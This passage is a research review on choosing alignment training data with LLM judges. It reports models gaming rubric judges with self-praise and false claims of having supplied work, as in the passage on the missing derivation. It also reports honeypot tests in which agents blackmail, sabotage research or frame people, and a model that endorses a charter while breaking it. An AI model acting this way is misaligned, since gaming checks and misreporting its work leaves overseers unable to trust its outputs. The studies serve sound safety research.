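When a language model writes a story in one pass, what a character says early on can influence what the model writes later, so a character who professes honesty in the first paragraph may be more likely to act honestly in the fifth. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites early evidence consistent with this. When language models simulate survey respondents, the respondents' beliefs match what they share with others almost perfectly, whereas the association is moderate in real people. Virtue words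 may therefore be a better guide to conduct in machine-written stories than in text by people. They would still be no guide to conduct in a generated brochure, because no one acts in it.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A judge's verdict on conduct may be right but rest on something other than the conduct. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and models the same 500 short moral scenarios. Three people judged each scenario. For three of the five kinds of scenario, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

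Their reasons differed more. In one scenario, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay at the toll booth, and he replies "No because I stole this car". The people and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel a toll, but every model called it morally wrong. This was typical of scenarios about excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent of the time), while these three models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The models also cited broken promises much less often than people did.

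The contrast is easy to overstate, because people didn't agree much about reasons either. When choosing the moral principles at stake in the excuse scenarios, two people had an average overlap of .265, and a person and a model had .235, where 1 would mean identical choices. All the annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. A model's stated reason also may not have influenced its verdict.

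Still, in their reasons the models focused on the theft, the most morally charged detail, rather than on how the excuse related to the duty. A judge could likewise give the warehouse log a high score for its moral tension rather than because the assistant told the manager about the miscount. That score would agree with a careful reader's, and the two would differ only on a text with the same tension in which the assistant did not tell the manager.

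### Companies that advertise integrity

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2009), Loughran, McDonald and Yun examined ethics-related terms in the annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2006. Companies that used the terms were more likely to be in "sin" industries such as tobacco, to face class-action lawsuits and to score poorly on measures of corporate governance. The researchers concluded that managers who portray their companies as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public.

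The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. A tobacco company may be candid, and a lawsuit isn't proof of misconduct. A company under suspicion also has more reason to write about ethics, so the trouble may have led to the ethical language. Either way, someone who picked annual reports by their ethical vocabulary would have picked more than the usual share of companies in trouble.

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared the integrity that companies advertise with the integrity that their employees perceive. The values that large American companies proclaimed had no apparent relationship with how well the companies performed, but companies did perform better where employees regarded top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Because the study measured business performance, it doesn't show whether companies that advertise integrity behave better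 than others. It does suggest that people who have watched managers at work know things about them that the managers' slogans don't reveal. Contreras's human raters were in a similar position to observe the models, and their ratings were also a better guide to behaviour than the models' self-descriptions, judging by how well they agreed with the judges.

### From models and firms to single documents

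Talk about virtue and demonstrated virtue can be positively correlated across models or companies but negatively correlated across documents. In an invented example, a careful developer publishes 100 documents about its assistant, of which fifty are brochures that praise its honesty and fifty are plain logs that show it. A careless developer also publishes 100 documents, of which ten are brochures, ten are logs that show honest conduct, and eighty concern other matters. The careful developer has more of both talk and demonstrations, so the correlation across developers is positive. No document contains both, so the correlation across documents is negative. A judge that selected for talk would get sixty brochures and no demonstrations, while a random draw from the 200 documents would contain 30 per cent demonstrations on average.

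Claims and honest acts can also appear in the same documents without being correlated across developers. If every developer published the same number of claims and the same number of honest acts, there would be no correlation across developers, even if every document with a claim also described an honest act. So we can't infer from the .09 in Contreras's study that virtue words are useless for finding demonstrations in a corpus, or from the .67 for honesty in Kocielnik and colleagues' study that they are useful.

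These studies can support a narrower inference about documents that describe real systems. If a press release calls an assistant honest, the weak link between self-description and behaviour is a reason not to treat that as evidence of how the assistant behaves. The weak link is irrelevant to whether a document depicts honest conduct.

For selecting data, it is useful to compare the share of documents that contain a demonstration among those with virtue talk and those without. Both shares probably vary with the kind of text. Novels and court reports often name a virtue and describe someone exercising it, whereas mission statements rarely describe anyone's actions. A language model that gives higher scores to documents with virtue words might therefore do little harm in a collection of fiction but a great deal in a crawl of company websites.

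## What happens when text is optimised against such a judge

A developer can use the judge to score existing documents, such as novels, court reports and company websites, or can have a language model write candidate documents and keep those with the highest scores. The judge's errors can affect the data more in the second case, and more still if the developer trains the writing model on the scores.

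### Keeping the best of several drafts

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts for each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Moonshot AI, in introducing its model Kimi K2, describes a related step in which simulated agents carry out tasks with tools and a judge filters the results against rubrics to find good training data.

Keeping the highest-scoring of n drafts is a form of optimisation, because the developer can raise the expected score by asking for more drafts. Suppose a generator writes about honest assistants, and 5 per cent of its drafts are talk-only documents that the judge gives a 5. The other 95 per cent show honest conduct and get at most a 4. A talk-only draft is then selected whenever at least one of the n drafts is talk-only, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 per cent for one draft, 19 per cent for four, 56 per cent for sixteen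 and 96 per cent for sixty-four. With sixty-four drafts, nearly all the selected documents are talk-only, even though the judge and the generator are unchanged. Extra drafts would have helped if the judge had given its top mark to the demonstrations instead.

Keeping the best of 64 drafts is much like keeping the top sixty-fourth of a web corpus, so the same arithmetic applies to both. But a generator can produce unlimited brochures, and a developer may well put the rubric in its prompt, whereas a web corpus contains a limited number, written for customers by people who had never seen the rubric.

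The developer can also train the generator on the winning drafts. If the generator then produces each kind of draft exactly as often as it appears among the winners, three rounds of best-of-four have the same effect as one round of best-of-64, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but take only twelve drafts per final document instead of 64. Reinforcement learning makes this feedback continuous. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve.

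Researchers don't appear to have published a test of any of these methods on alignment content. But they have studied reinforcement learning against rubrics for chatbot answers, where the counterpart of virtue talk is self-praise in the answer.

### An experiment with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody can tell how much of a rising score reflects better answers, because the judge's errors are part of the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding an error of their own. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1, while a second looks only for a chosen feature. The model receives

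reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A half-right answer with the feature therefore earns as much as a perfect answer without it. "Clean" only means that the score excludes the bonus. Two of the researchers checked it by hand at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on VerInstruct (instructions with constraints to follow) and separately on HealthBench (medical conversations). Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words, a fixed format, a tone with phrases of blessing, or explicit self-praise.

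In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the model's results on separate tests of the skill it was supposed to learn. For VerInstruct, the test was strict instruction following on the benchmark IFBench, and for HealthBench it was HealthBench's own score.

| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
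| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for tone | not exploited | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise lowered scores the most on both tests, by 9.6 points on instruction following and 11.3 on HealthBench compared with training without a bonus. On both, the model ended up scoring lower than before training. With the bonus for words, the model still improved slightly on HealthBench.

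Another language model might not have detected the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favoured some of the same habits. But the model trained to praise itself on HealthBench scored lower on Arena-Hard, at 8.5 against 10.6, so self-praise doesn't reliably escape detection by another model.

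The researchers planted the bias, so the experiment shows what can happen if a judge rewards self-praise, but not how many judges do. The bonus was also large, at half the scale. When they reduced the word bonus to 0.3 on HealthBench, the model took 133 training steps to start exploiting it instead of 91. They do not report varying the bonus for self-praise.

### Why self-praise took hold late

Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Reward hacking through self-praise started much later than through the other features on both datasets.

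| Feature | Dataset | Starting step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio is their explanation. It measures whether good answers contained the feature more or less often than bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

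OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

Here B means that an answer has the feature, and T means that its clean score is above 0.5. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10 per cent of the bad answers contained self-praise, about 5.6 per cent of the good ones did. Training favours good answers from the start, so it also favours features that tend to accompany them. A feature found mostly in bad answers lacks this advantage, so the model takes longer to learn that it increases the reward.

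Self-praise clearly started late in both runs, but the explanation is less certain. Wang, Hao and colleagues say that the relationship between odds ratio and starting step held when they changed the size of the bonus, but some of their figures show the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but started later, at step 316 instead of 133. With a bonus of 1, format again had the higher ratio (0.95 against 0.87) and started later (step 262 against 70). These pairs compare different datasets, but the original pattern does too.

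Rarity might also explain the delay. An odds ratio doesn't show how often a feature occurs, and the model can't learn that self-praise is rewarded until it has written some. The researchers suggest that rarity is why the model never exploited tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. Difficulty is a poor explanation, at least for self-praise, because Qwen3-4B produced it in 95 per cent of trials when simply asked to, compared with 66 per cent for the format.

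A developer who inspected the VerInstruct model at step 400 would have found little self-praise and might have concluded that the judge was safe. Once hacking began, the exploited feature spread quickly in every run except the one that rewarded format. Monitors that read a few answers at a time, without comparing them across training, missed three of the six cases, including self-praise on HealthBench. An agent that compared early and late answers found all six and put the start of self-praise at steps 482 and 454, close to where the researchers had placed it.

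If the odds-ratio account is right, virtue talk could become common in stories sooner than self-praise did in answers. Authors who show honest conduct often call it honest too, which would put the ratio above 1. This positive correlation helped the developer in the linear model of selection, but under continued training it might help only at first. The generator would learn the virtue talk along with the conduct, and could then stop showing the conduct if the talk alone kept the score high.

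### Self-praise without a planted bias

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw something similar with an unaltered judge. They compared two ways of preparing small models for reinforcement learning on science questions that each had their own rubric. In the baseline, the small model first imitated finished answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the alternative, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities. Models prepared either way then trained against Qwen3-32B as the judge.

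One question asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in statistical physics. The baseline model wrote that its answer contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, but it did not provide the derivation. The judge gave this answer 1.000. The other model wrote out explicit formulas and got 0.648.

By step 600, a phrase search flagged 75.2 per cent of the baseline's answers for mentioning the rubric or containing favourable claims about their own correctness, structure or length. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57. Like GPT-4 in the counterspeech experiment, the judge was much better at distinguishing claimed quality from demonstrated quality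 when prompted to do so.

The alternative model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weak evidence that the grader scores good answers fairly under the stricter prompt, because the search had flagged only 1.7 per cent of that model's answers for regrading. The size of the collapse may also depend on the run or the grader. In the paper's main comparison on the same set of questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer and had to quote supporting text. Baseline models of two sizes still scored 0.682 and 0.815.

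The researchers suggest that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and reinforcement learning amplified. The larger model's prompt had told it not to mention the rubric, but that instruction may not have been enough. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score, the model in a new baseline run learned to write outlines that named the required content without supplying it and still earned credit. A developer who shows a document generator the scoring rubric creates similar conditions, and could get either claims of compliance or outlines.

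*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues had earlier seen models fool rubric judges with long self-evaluations. Wang, Hao and colleagues count *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) among the papers that document exploits of this general kind, which include self-praise, padding and flattery. In an outside test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-Preview, a model trained with rubric anchors, beat its starting model on Arena-Hard but did worse at following instructions. The self-praising VerInstruct model shows roughly the same pattern, but a model with different faults might show it too, and the test didn't examine the cause.

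Developers have also written rules against related habits. The rubrics in *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) assess whether an answer avoids unwarranted flattery and "metacommentary", meaning remarks about the question or the conversation instead of the substance. Such rules suggest that the developers considered these habits worth guarding against, but they don't show how often the habits appeared.

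### When the rubric is at fault

The judge was wrong to credit a missing derivation, because the rubric asked for the derivation itself. In other cases the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two sources of error and reports that exploitation grew during training. One recurring fault was "imprecise topical matching", where a judge credits text for being on roughly the right subject. A judge that accepts an essay about honesty as a depiction of honest conduct would make much the same mistake.

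*CARE* (2026) further divides bad rubrics into those with a loophole in a criterion and those that fail to cover some form of hacking. Both faults are more likely to matter when a language model writes the rubric and nobody checks it.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested generated rubrics on questions that the evidence cannot answer, where the honest response is to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents supplied report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A rubric generated by Claude Sonnet offered 15 points for stating a percentage, 15 for avoiding any hedging and 20 for giving 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer of 0.0 per cent scored 100 out of 100, while an answer that explained why nobody could derive the figure scored 36.

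The benchmark has 169 questions of this kind. For each one, a model writes a rubric, Claude Opus 5 writes an answer designed to exploit it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer alongside an honest one. A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer scores at least as well as the honest one and a further check finds that it makes claims the evidence doesn't permit. Across 150 questions, the exploitation rate ranged from 8 per cent for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26 per cent for rubrics by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36 to 98 per cent, but rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited.

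These rates depend heavily on the final check. Qin and colleagues tried three set-ups of that check, changing nothing else, and got rates of 33.3, 75.6 and 66.7 per cent for one generator's 45 rubrics. The exploiting answers also came from a strong model that had read the rubric and been told to beat it. A generator that never sees the rubric would presumably find fewer loopholes, though training might lead it to some of them. The ivermectin rubric is still a direct warning for alignment content, because it penalised honest conduct and rewarded sounding like someone who knows the answer.

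Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, trace the problem to criteria that a generated rubric omits or leaves too vague. In their simplest example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

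The revised rubrics were 77.1 per cent accurate at identifying the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written in one step reached 70.1 per cent, and the best competing method reached 74.0. Both parts of the method contributed, since asking a model to imagine weaknesses without writing out the bad answers gave only 71.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues also report that their method gave the best results after reinforcement learning in 13 of 15 settings.

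The stock-keeping brochure would be an obvious attack on the rubric that scores how strongly a text "reflects honesty in AI systems". But RubricArmor repairs only the defects that its quality judge confirms, so if that judge also rates the brochure as a good portrayal of honesty, the criterion remains unchanged.

### From answers to documents

Applying these findings to alignment content requires several steps that nobody seems to have tested. An answer that claims to meet the criteria is describing itself, in effect to the grader, while a brochure that praises an assistant is making an assertion about the assistant. A judge might reject either one and accept the other. The brochure's praise seems easier to accept when the rubric is vague, because the brochure really is about honesty, whereas the answer did not contain the derivation.

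The pressure on the writing model may also be much weaker. Qwen3-4B started praising itself only after more than 450 steps of reinforcement learning, while many developers may only choose among drafts. If one draft in a thousand only talks about virtue, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises the share of such documents to at most 1.6 per cent. The danger depends on what the developer asks for, because some kinds of text contain far more virtue talk than others.

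The harm would also fall on a different model, the one trained on the documents. In CHERRL, the model that learned to praise itself was the one that got worse at its task. A developer who uses a model only to generate documents doesn't need it to be good at anything else. The fall from 33.3 to 23.7 in instruction following therefore doesn't estimate how the documents would affect the model trained on them.

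## What models learn from talk about virtue and from shown conduct

Whether a judge's mistakes matter depends on what a model learns from documents that praise virtue without showing it, and nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would train one model on praise of honest AI systems and another on records of what honest AI systems did, then compare their behavior. Several experiments come close, but each also changes other variables.

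### Good choices with their reasons

The documents that Tice and colleagues added to encourage good behaviour are examples of explained conduct, since each includes the AI's reasons for its choice. The researchers tested their 6.9-billion-parameter model on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They designed the bad action to be tempting, for instance because it would save the AI from shutdown or gain it resources.

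The fall in misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, mentioned earlier, was measured on 2,671 of these questions. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents from each of the same questions, so the training text came close to containing the answers. But they generated no documents from the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook, and on those the rate still fell from 40 to 6 per cent. This is good evidence that text about AI systems can change how a model predicts an AI will act. It can't show which part of the text was responsible, because the documents combined topic, temptation, act and reason.

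The study includes a small comparison with praise, which was in the prompt rather than the training data. After further training as assistants, the models answered the questions again under several prompts. The model without extra documents chose the bad action 41 per cent of the time when the prompt described it as an AI assistant, 40 per cent when described as a helpful one, and 34 per cent when described as helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read the documents chose the bad action 12 per cent of the time under the plain prompt, a much larger reduction than the virtue words produced. Assistant training may already have tied words like "honest" to particular behaviour, so this comparison is only weak evidence of what the words would teach in a document.

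In an appendix, Tice and colleagues describe two sets of training data that are closer to unspecific praise. For the first, of 5,219 texts, they added a happy and steadfast AI companion to out-of-copyright fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn*. For the second, of 28,872 stories, they invented a word for a kind of being that behaves according to a list of good principles. Both sets worked substantially worse than the main documents.

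The sets differ in too many ways for this result to count against training on general good character. The rewritten books average almost 170,000 tokens and the other stories about 12,000, compared with roughly 740 for the main documents, so a much smaller part of the text concerns what the AI does. The main documents also resemble the test questions far more closely. Tice and colleagues mention both explanations. The books also show a steadfast companion's conduct, though usually with low stakes, so they do more than praise virtue.

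### Opposite conduct on the same topic

If a model learns from the conduct in a document, good and bad conduct should have opposite effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, tested this on a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. This step was midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, chosen set of data. A third copy skipped it. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

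On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On seven tests in chat format, that order did not hold. The model trained on good conduct and the model trained on bad conduct scored about the same on five of them. The good-conduct model did better in a blackmail scenario, and the bad-conduct model did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third model on all seven. When the models worked as agents, in tests of covert rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

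OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. If so, the conduct in a document hardly matters compared with its topic, and a judge that confused topic with conduct would do little harm.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The third model received no extra documents, so additional text on an unrelated subject might have helped just as much. The documents in the bad set also do more than give bad examples. One is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. The article then discusses what the silence implies for the design of safer systems. A model could learn from this that AI systems conceal flaws, or that people regard concealment as a problem. Both sets also describe ways an AI might misbehave, while a brochure that calls an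 assistant honest describes none. So even if salience explains the result, brochures might not produce it.

Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit the salience account. They trained one model on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining. After assistant training, it chose the bad action 27 per cent of the time under the plain prompt, compared with 41 per cent for the model trained without them. But when they added such documents only during midtraining, the rate was 47 per cent. OpenAI also added its documents during midtraining and found no comparable harm outside the original questions, perhaps because its tests were less like the documents or its later training was much longer.

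### Correct conduct with more and less reasoning

In a study by Anthropic, training on transcripts selected for the assistant's conduct reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three honeypot tests, in which an AI agent could further its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and had a judge keep only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these demonstrations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

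Selecting transcripts with a preference model worked even worse. Anthropic trains such models to score answers for reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues believe this one was poor at recognising proper behaviour in these situations.

They then changed how the assistant answered by adding instructions to the prompt while generating transcripts, and deleted these instructions before training. The most successful version told the assistant to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, but its answers now contained more reasoning about ethics. The table compares the results with those from another dataset, in which users ask for advice.

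| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | not reported | 19% |

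The difference between 15 and 3 per cent is the best available evidence that models learn more from conduct that is explained than from conduct that is only shown. Kutasov and colleagues found much the same difference when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain it.

The contrast is less clear in the transcripts the researchers quote. In one produced without special instructions, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system and briefly explains that doing so "would compromise my integrity". In one produced with the instructions, the assistant describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception" and also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The better transcripts may therefore combine more reasons, more claims of virtue and better conduct. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reasoning, which is plausible,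 but they didn't vary it separately.

### Advice about someone else's choice

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one transcript, which Kutasov and colleagues say they picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and explains what they should find out first.

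Claude's refusal to set the figure is conduct in a limited sense, since an adviser can overstep. But Claude isn't threatened with being switched off and has nothing to gain from a bad answer. Most of the transcript is talk about a decision that other people will make, so a judge looking for an agent that resists temptation would probably reject the transcript. Yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on honeypot transcripts mainly improved behaviour in honeypot tests.

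The result depended largely on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step the rate was 19 per cent, close to the 22 per cent with no advice data at all. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only from about 1 to 2 per cent. The unrevised answers were also advice on ethical dilemmas, written under instructions to follow the constitution, and presumably used plenty of moral vocabulary, but the model learned little from them.

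The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the tone, and Kutasov and colleagues don't separate these. The result still gives some support to using language models to assess text. Claude was in effect revising answers towards its own understanding of good conduct, and this improved the trained model's behaviour in tests that neither the users nor the advice had mentioned. Optimising text with a model's judgment needn't produce empty praise, at least when the model has a detailed standard to work from.

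### Documents about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also had Claude write documents about the constitution. They trained models on these by synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents rather than chats. Much of this material is virtue talk. Some documents state that Claude tends or prefers to behave in a certain way. Others discuss the constitution much as a student might write about a country's constitution. These open-ended discussions were among the most effective types of document, along with imitations of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts.

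Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the rate of blackmail from over 60 to 25 per cent. In another run that emphasized stories about admirable AI systems, the rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The constitution doesn't directly mention the blackmail scenario, so the models had to apply something general they had learned.

Talk about virtue doesn't account for all of the improvement. The instructions for writing the documents allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations with it, so some texts probably contained demonstrations. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction alone also reduced misbehaviour significantly. Later, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents lowered rates of misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories describe a character's deliberations and state of mind as well as its actions,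 and many are about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues wrote them to portray good mental health, such as calmness under criticism, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues. They suspect that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions, and Anthropic's models are far more capable. Anthropic's stories also explain the AI's reasons for acting, whereas characters in Tice and colleagues' stories, such as a cheerful companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft, may seldom have to justify what they do.

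A model can learn an assertion about Claude without applying it to itself. After training on the constitution documents, models answered open questions differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The difference remained when the researchers added good answers about values to the later training, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character of Claude. This suggests that a document stating "Claude is honest" may teach a fact about somebody called Claude rather than about the model itself. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the test scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

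Models that could recall the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models had absorbed the constitution's content and not only memorised it. But training on more of the documents could both improve recall and reduce blackmail without one change causing the other.

### Descriptions in place of worked examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) replaced shown conduct with talk while keeping the amount of text the same. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores cost. For example, the charter assigns a voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year. The researchers midtrained models on documents about the whole charter, fine-tuned them on examples that illustrated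 five of its seven clauses, and tested them on the other two.

Without charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two untaught clauses in 19 per cent of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 26 per cent. After 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, these rates rose to 53 and 37 per cent respectively. Many of the midtraining documents showed AI clerks applying the clauses. Baines and colleagues therefore replaced these demonstrations with an equal number of tokens asserting, in general terms, that models adhere to the clauses. With this change, the gain from midtraining shrank in both models.

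How much the gain shrank is uncertain, because Baines and colleagues write only that it fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. If these are the fractions lost, descriptions alone gave about 28 per cent for GLM and 33 per cent for Gemma. If they are the fractions that remained, descriptions alone gave about 44 and 30 per cent. Either way, descriptions preserved between a quarter and three quarters of the gain.

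This result favours demonstrations, but it may not apply to honesty. The charter is a procedure with several tie-breaking rules, and a worked example shows how to follow it. Most models presumably know how to tell the truth, so they may need examples less. The demonstrations of the other five clauses also stayed in the corpus, which may have helped models use the descriptions. The researchers trained most versions only once, and the whole gain for Gemma was just 11 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

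The same experiments show that a model can still endorse a rule after it has stopped following it. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after charter midtraining and fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the researchers changed 164 of these examples to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent, but both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. Another charter-trained model, which reasoned before answering, sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues can't say whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In either case, asking these models about their principles would have told a developer little about their choices.

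*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether assertions could stop a model that learns to hack rewards from becoming misaligned more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, trained on about 56,000 documents claiming that reward hacking is compatible with good character because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. According to the paper's full title, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues' documents also failed to protect against it, so explained conduct has no obvious advantage over assertions here.

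### Values in use and beliefs that nobody names

The description of a value can be a poor guide to what a model learns by practising it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained models to follow one value at a time. They then measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others. If a model's score for a second value was a before training and a′ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect is

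G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, closes half of the remaining distance to 1, so G is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from the similarity between values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method compared a model's internal activity when it applied each value in a concrete situation, and reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation possible for a measure of this type was about 0.89. They also cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which few people would predict from the word "empathy".

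All the models in this study learned from responses that fitted a value or from preferences between responses, so the study can't show that training on descriptions would fail. It is only indirectly relevant to document selection. A developer who collects text because its description of a virtue sounds right can't assume that a model trained on it will behave as described.

In another experiment, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote about 343 reactions to express each of six beliefs, including the belief that one is incapable and the belief that one is capable. At most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained words that name the belief. After training, the models also favoured the trained belief on kinds of questions the training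 hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why something had happened. They chose the matching answer in 31 to 41 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent.

The training also changed what models did. Models trained on the belief that they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even on questions that both could answer correctly. Models can evidently learn a trait from examples that never name it. This is encouraging because it suggests that documents like the warehouse log, which never uses the word "honest", may still teach honesty.

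However, the effect was strongest when the reactions were the model's own replies, and a log describes somebody else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of matching answers rose by 22.0 points after training on its own replies. It rose by 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of a person called Sam and by 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet, so text about others kept at least half of the effect.

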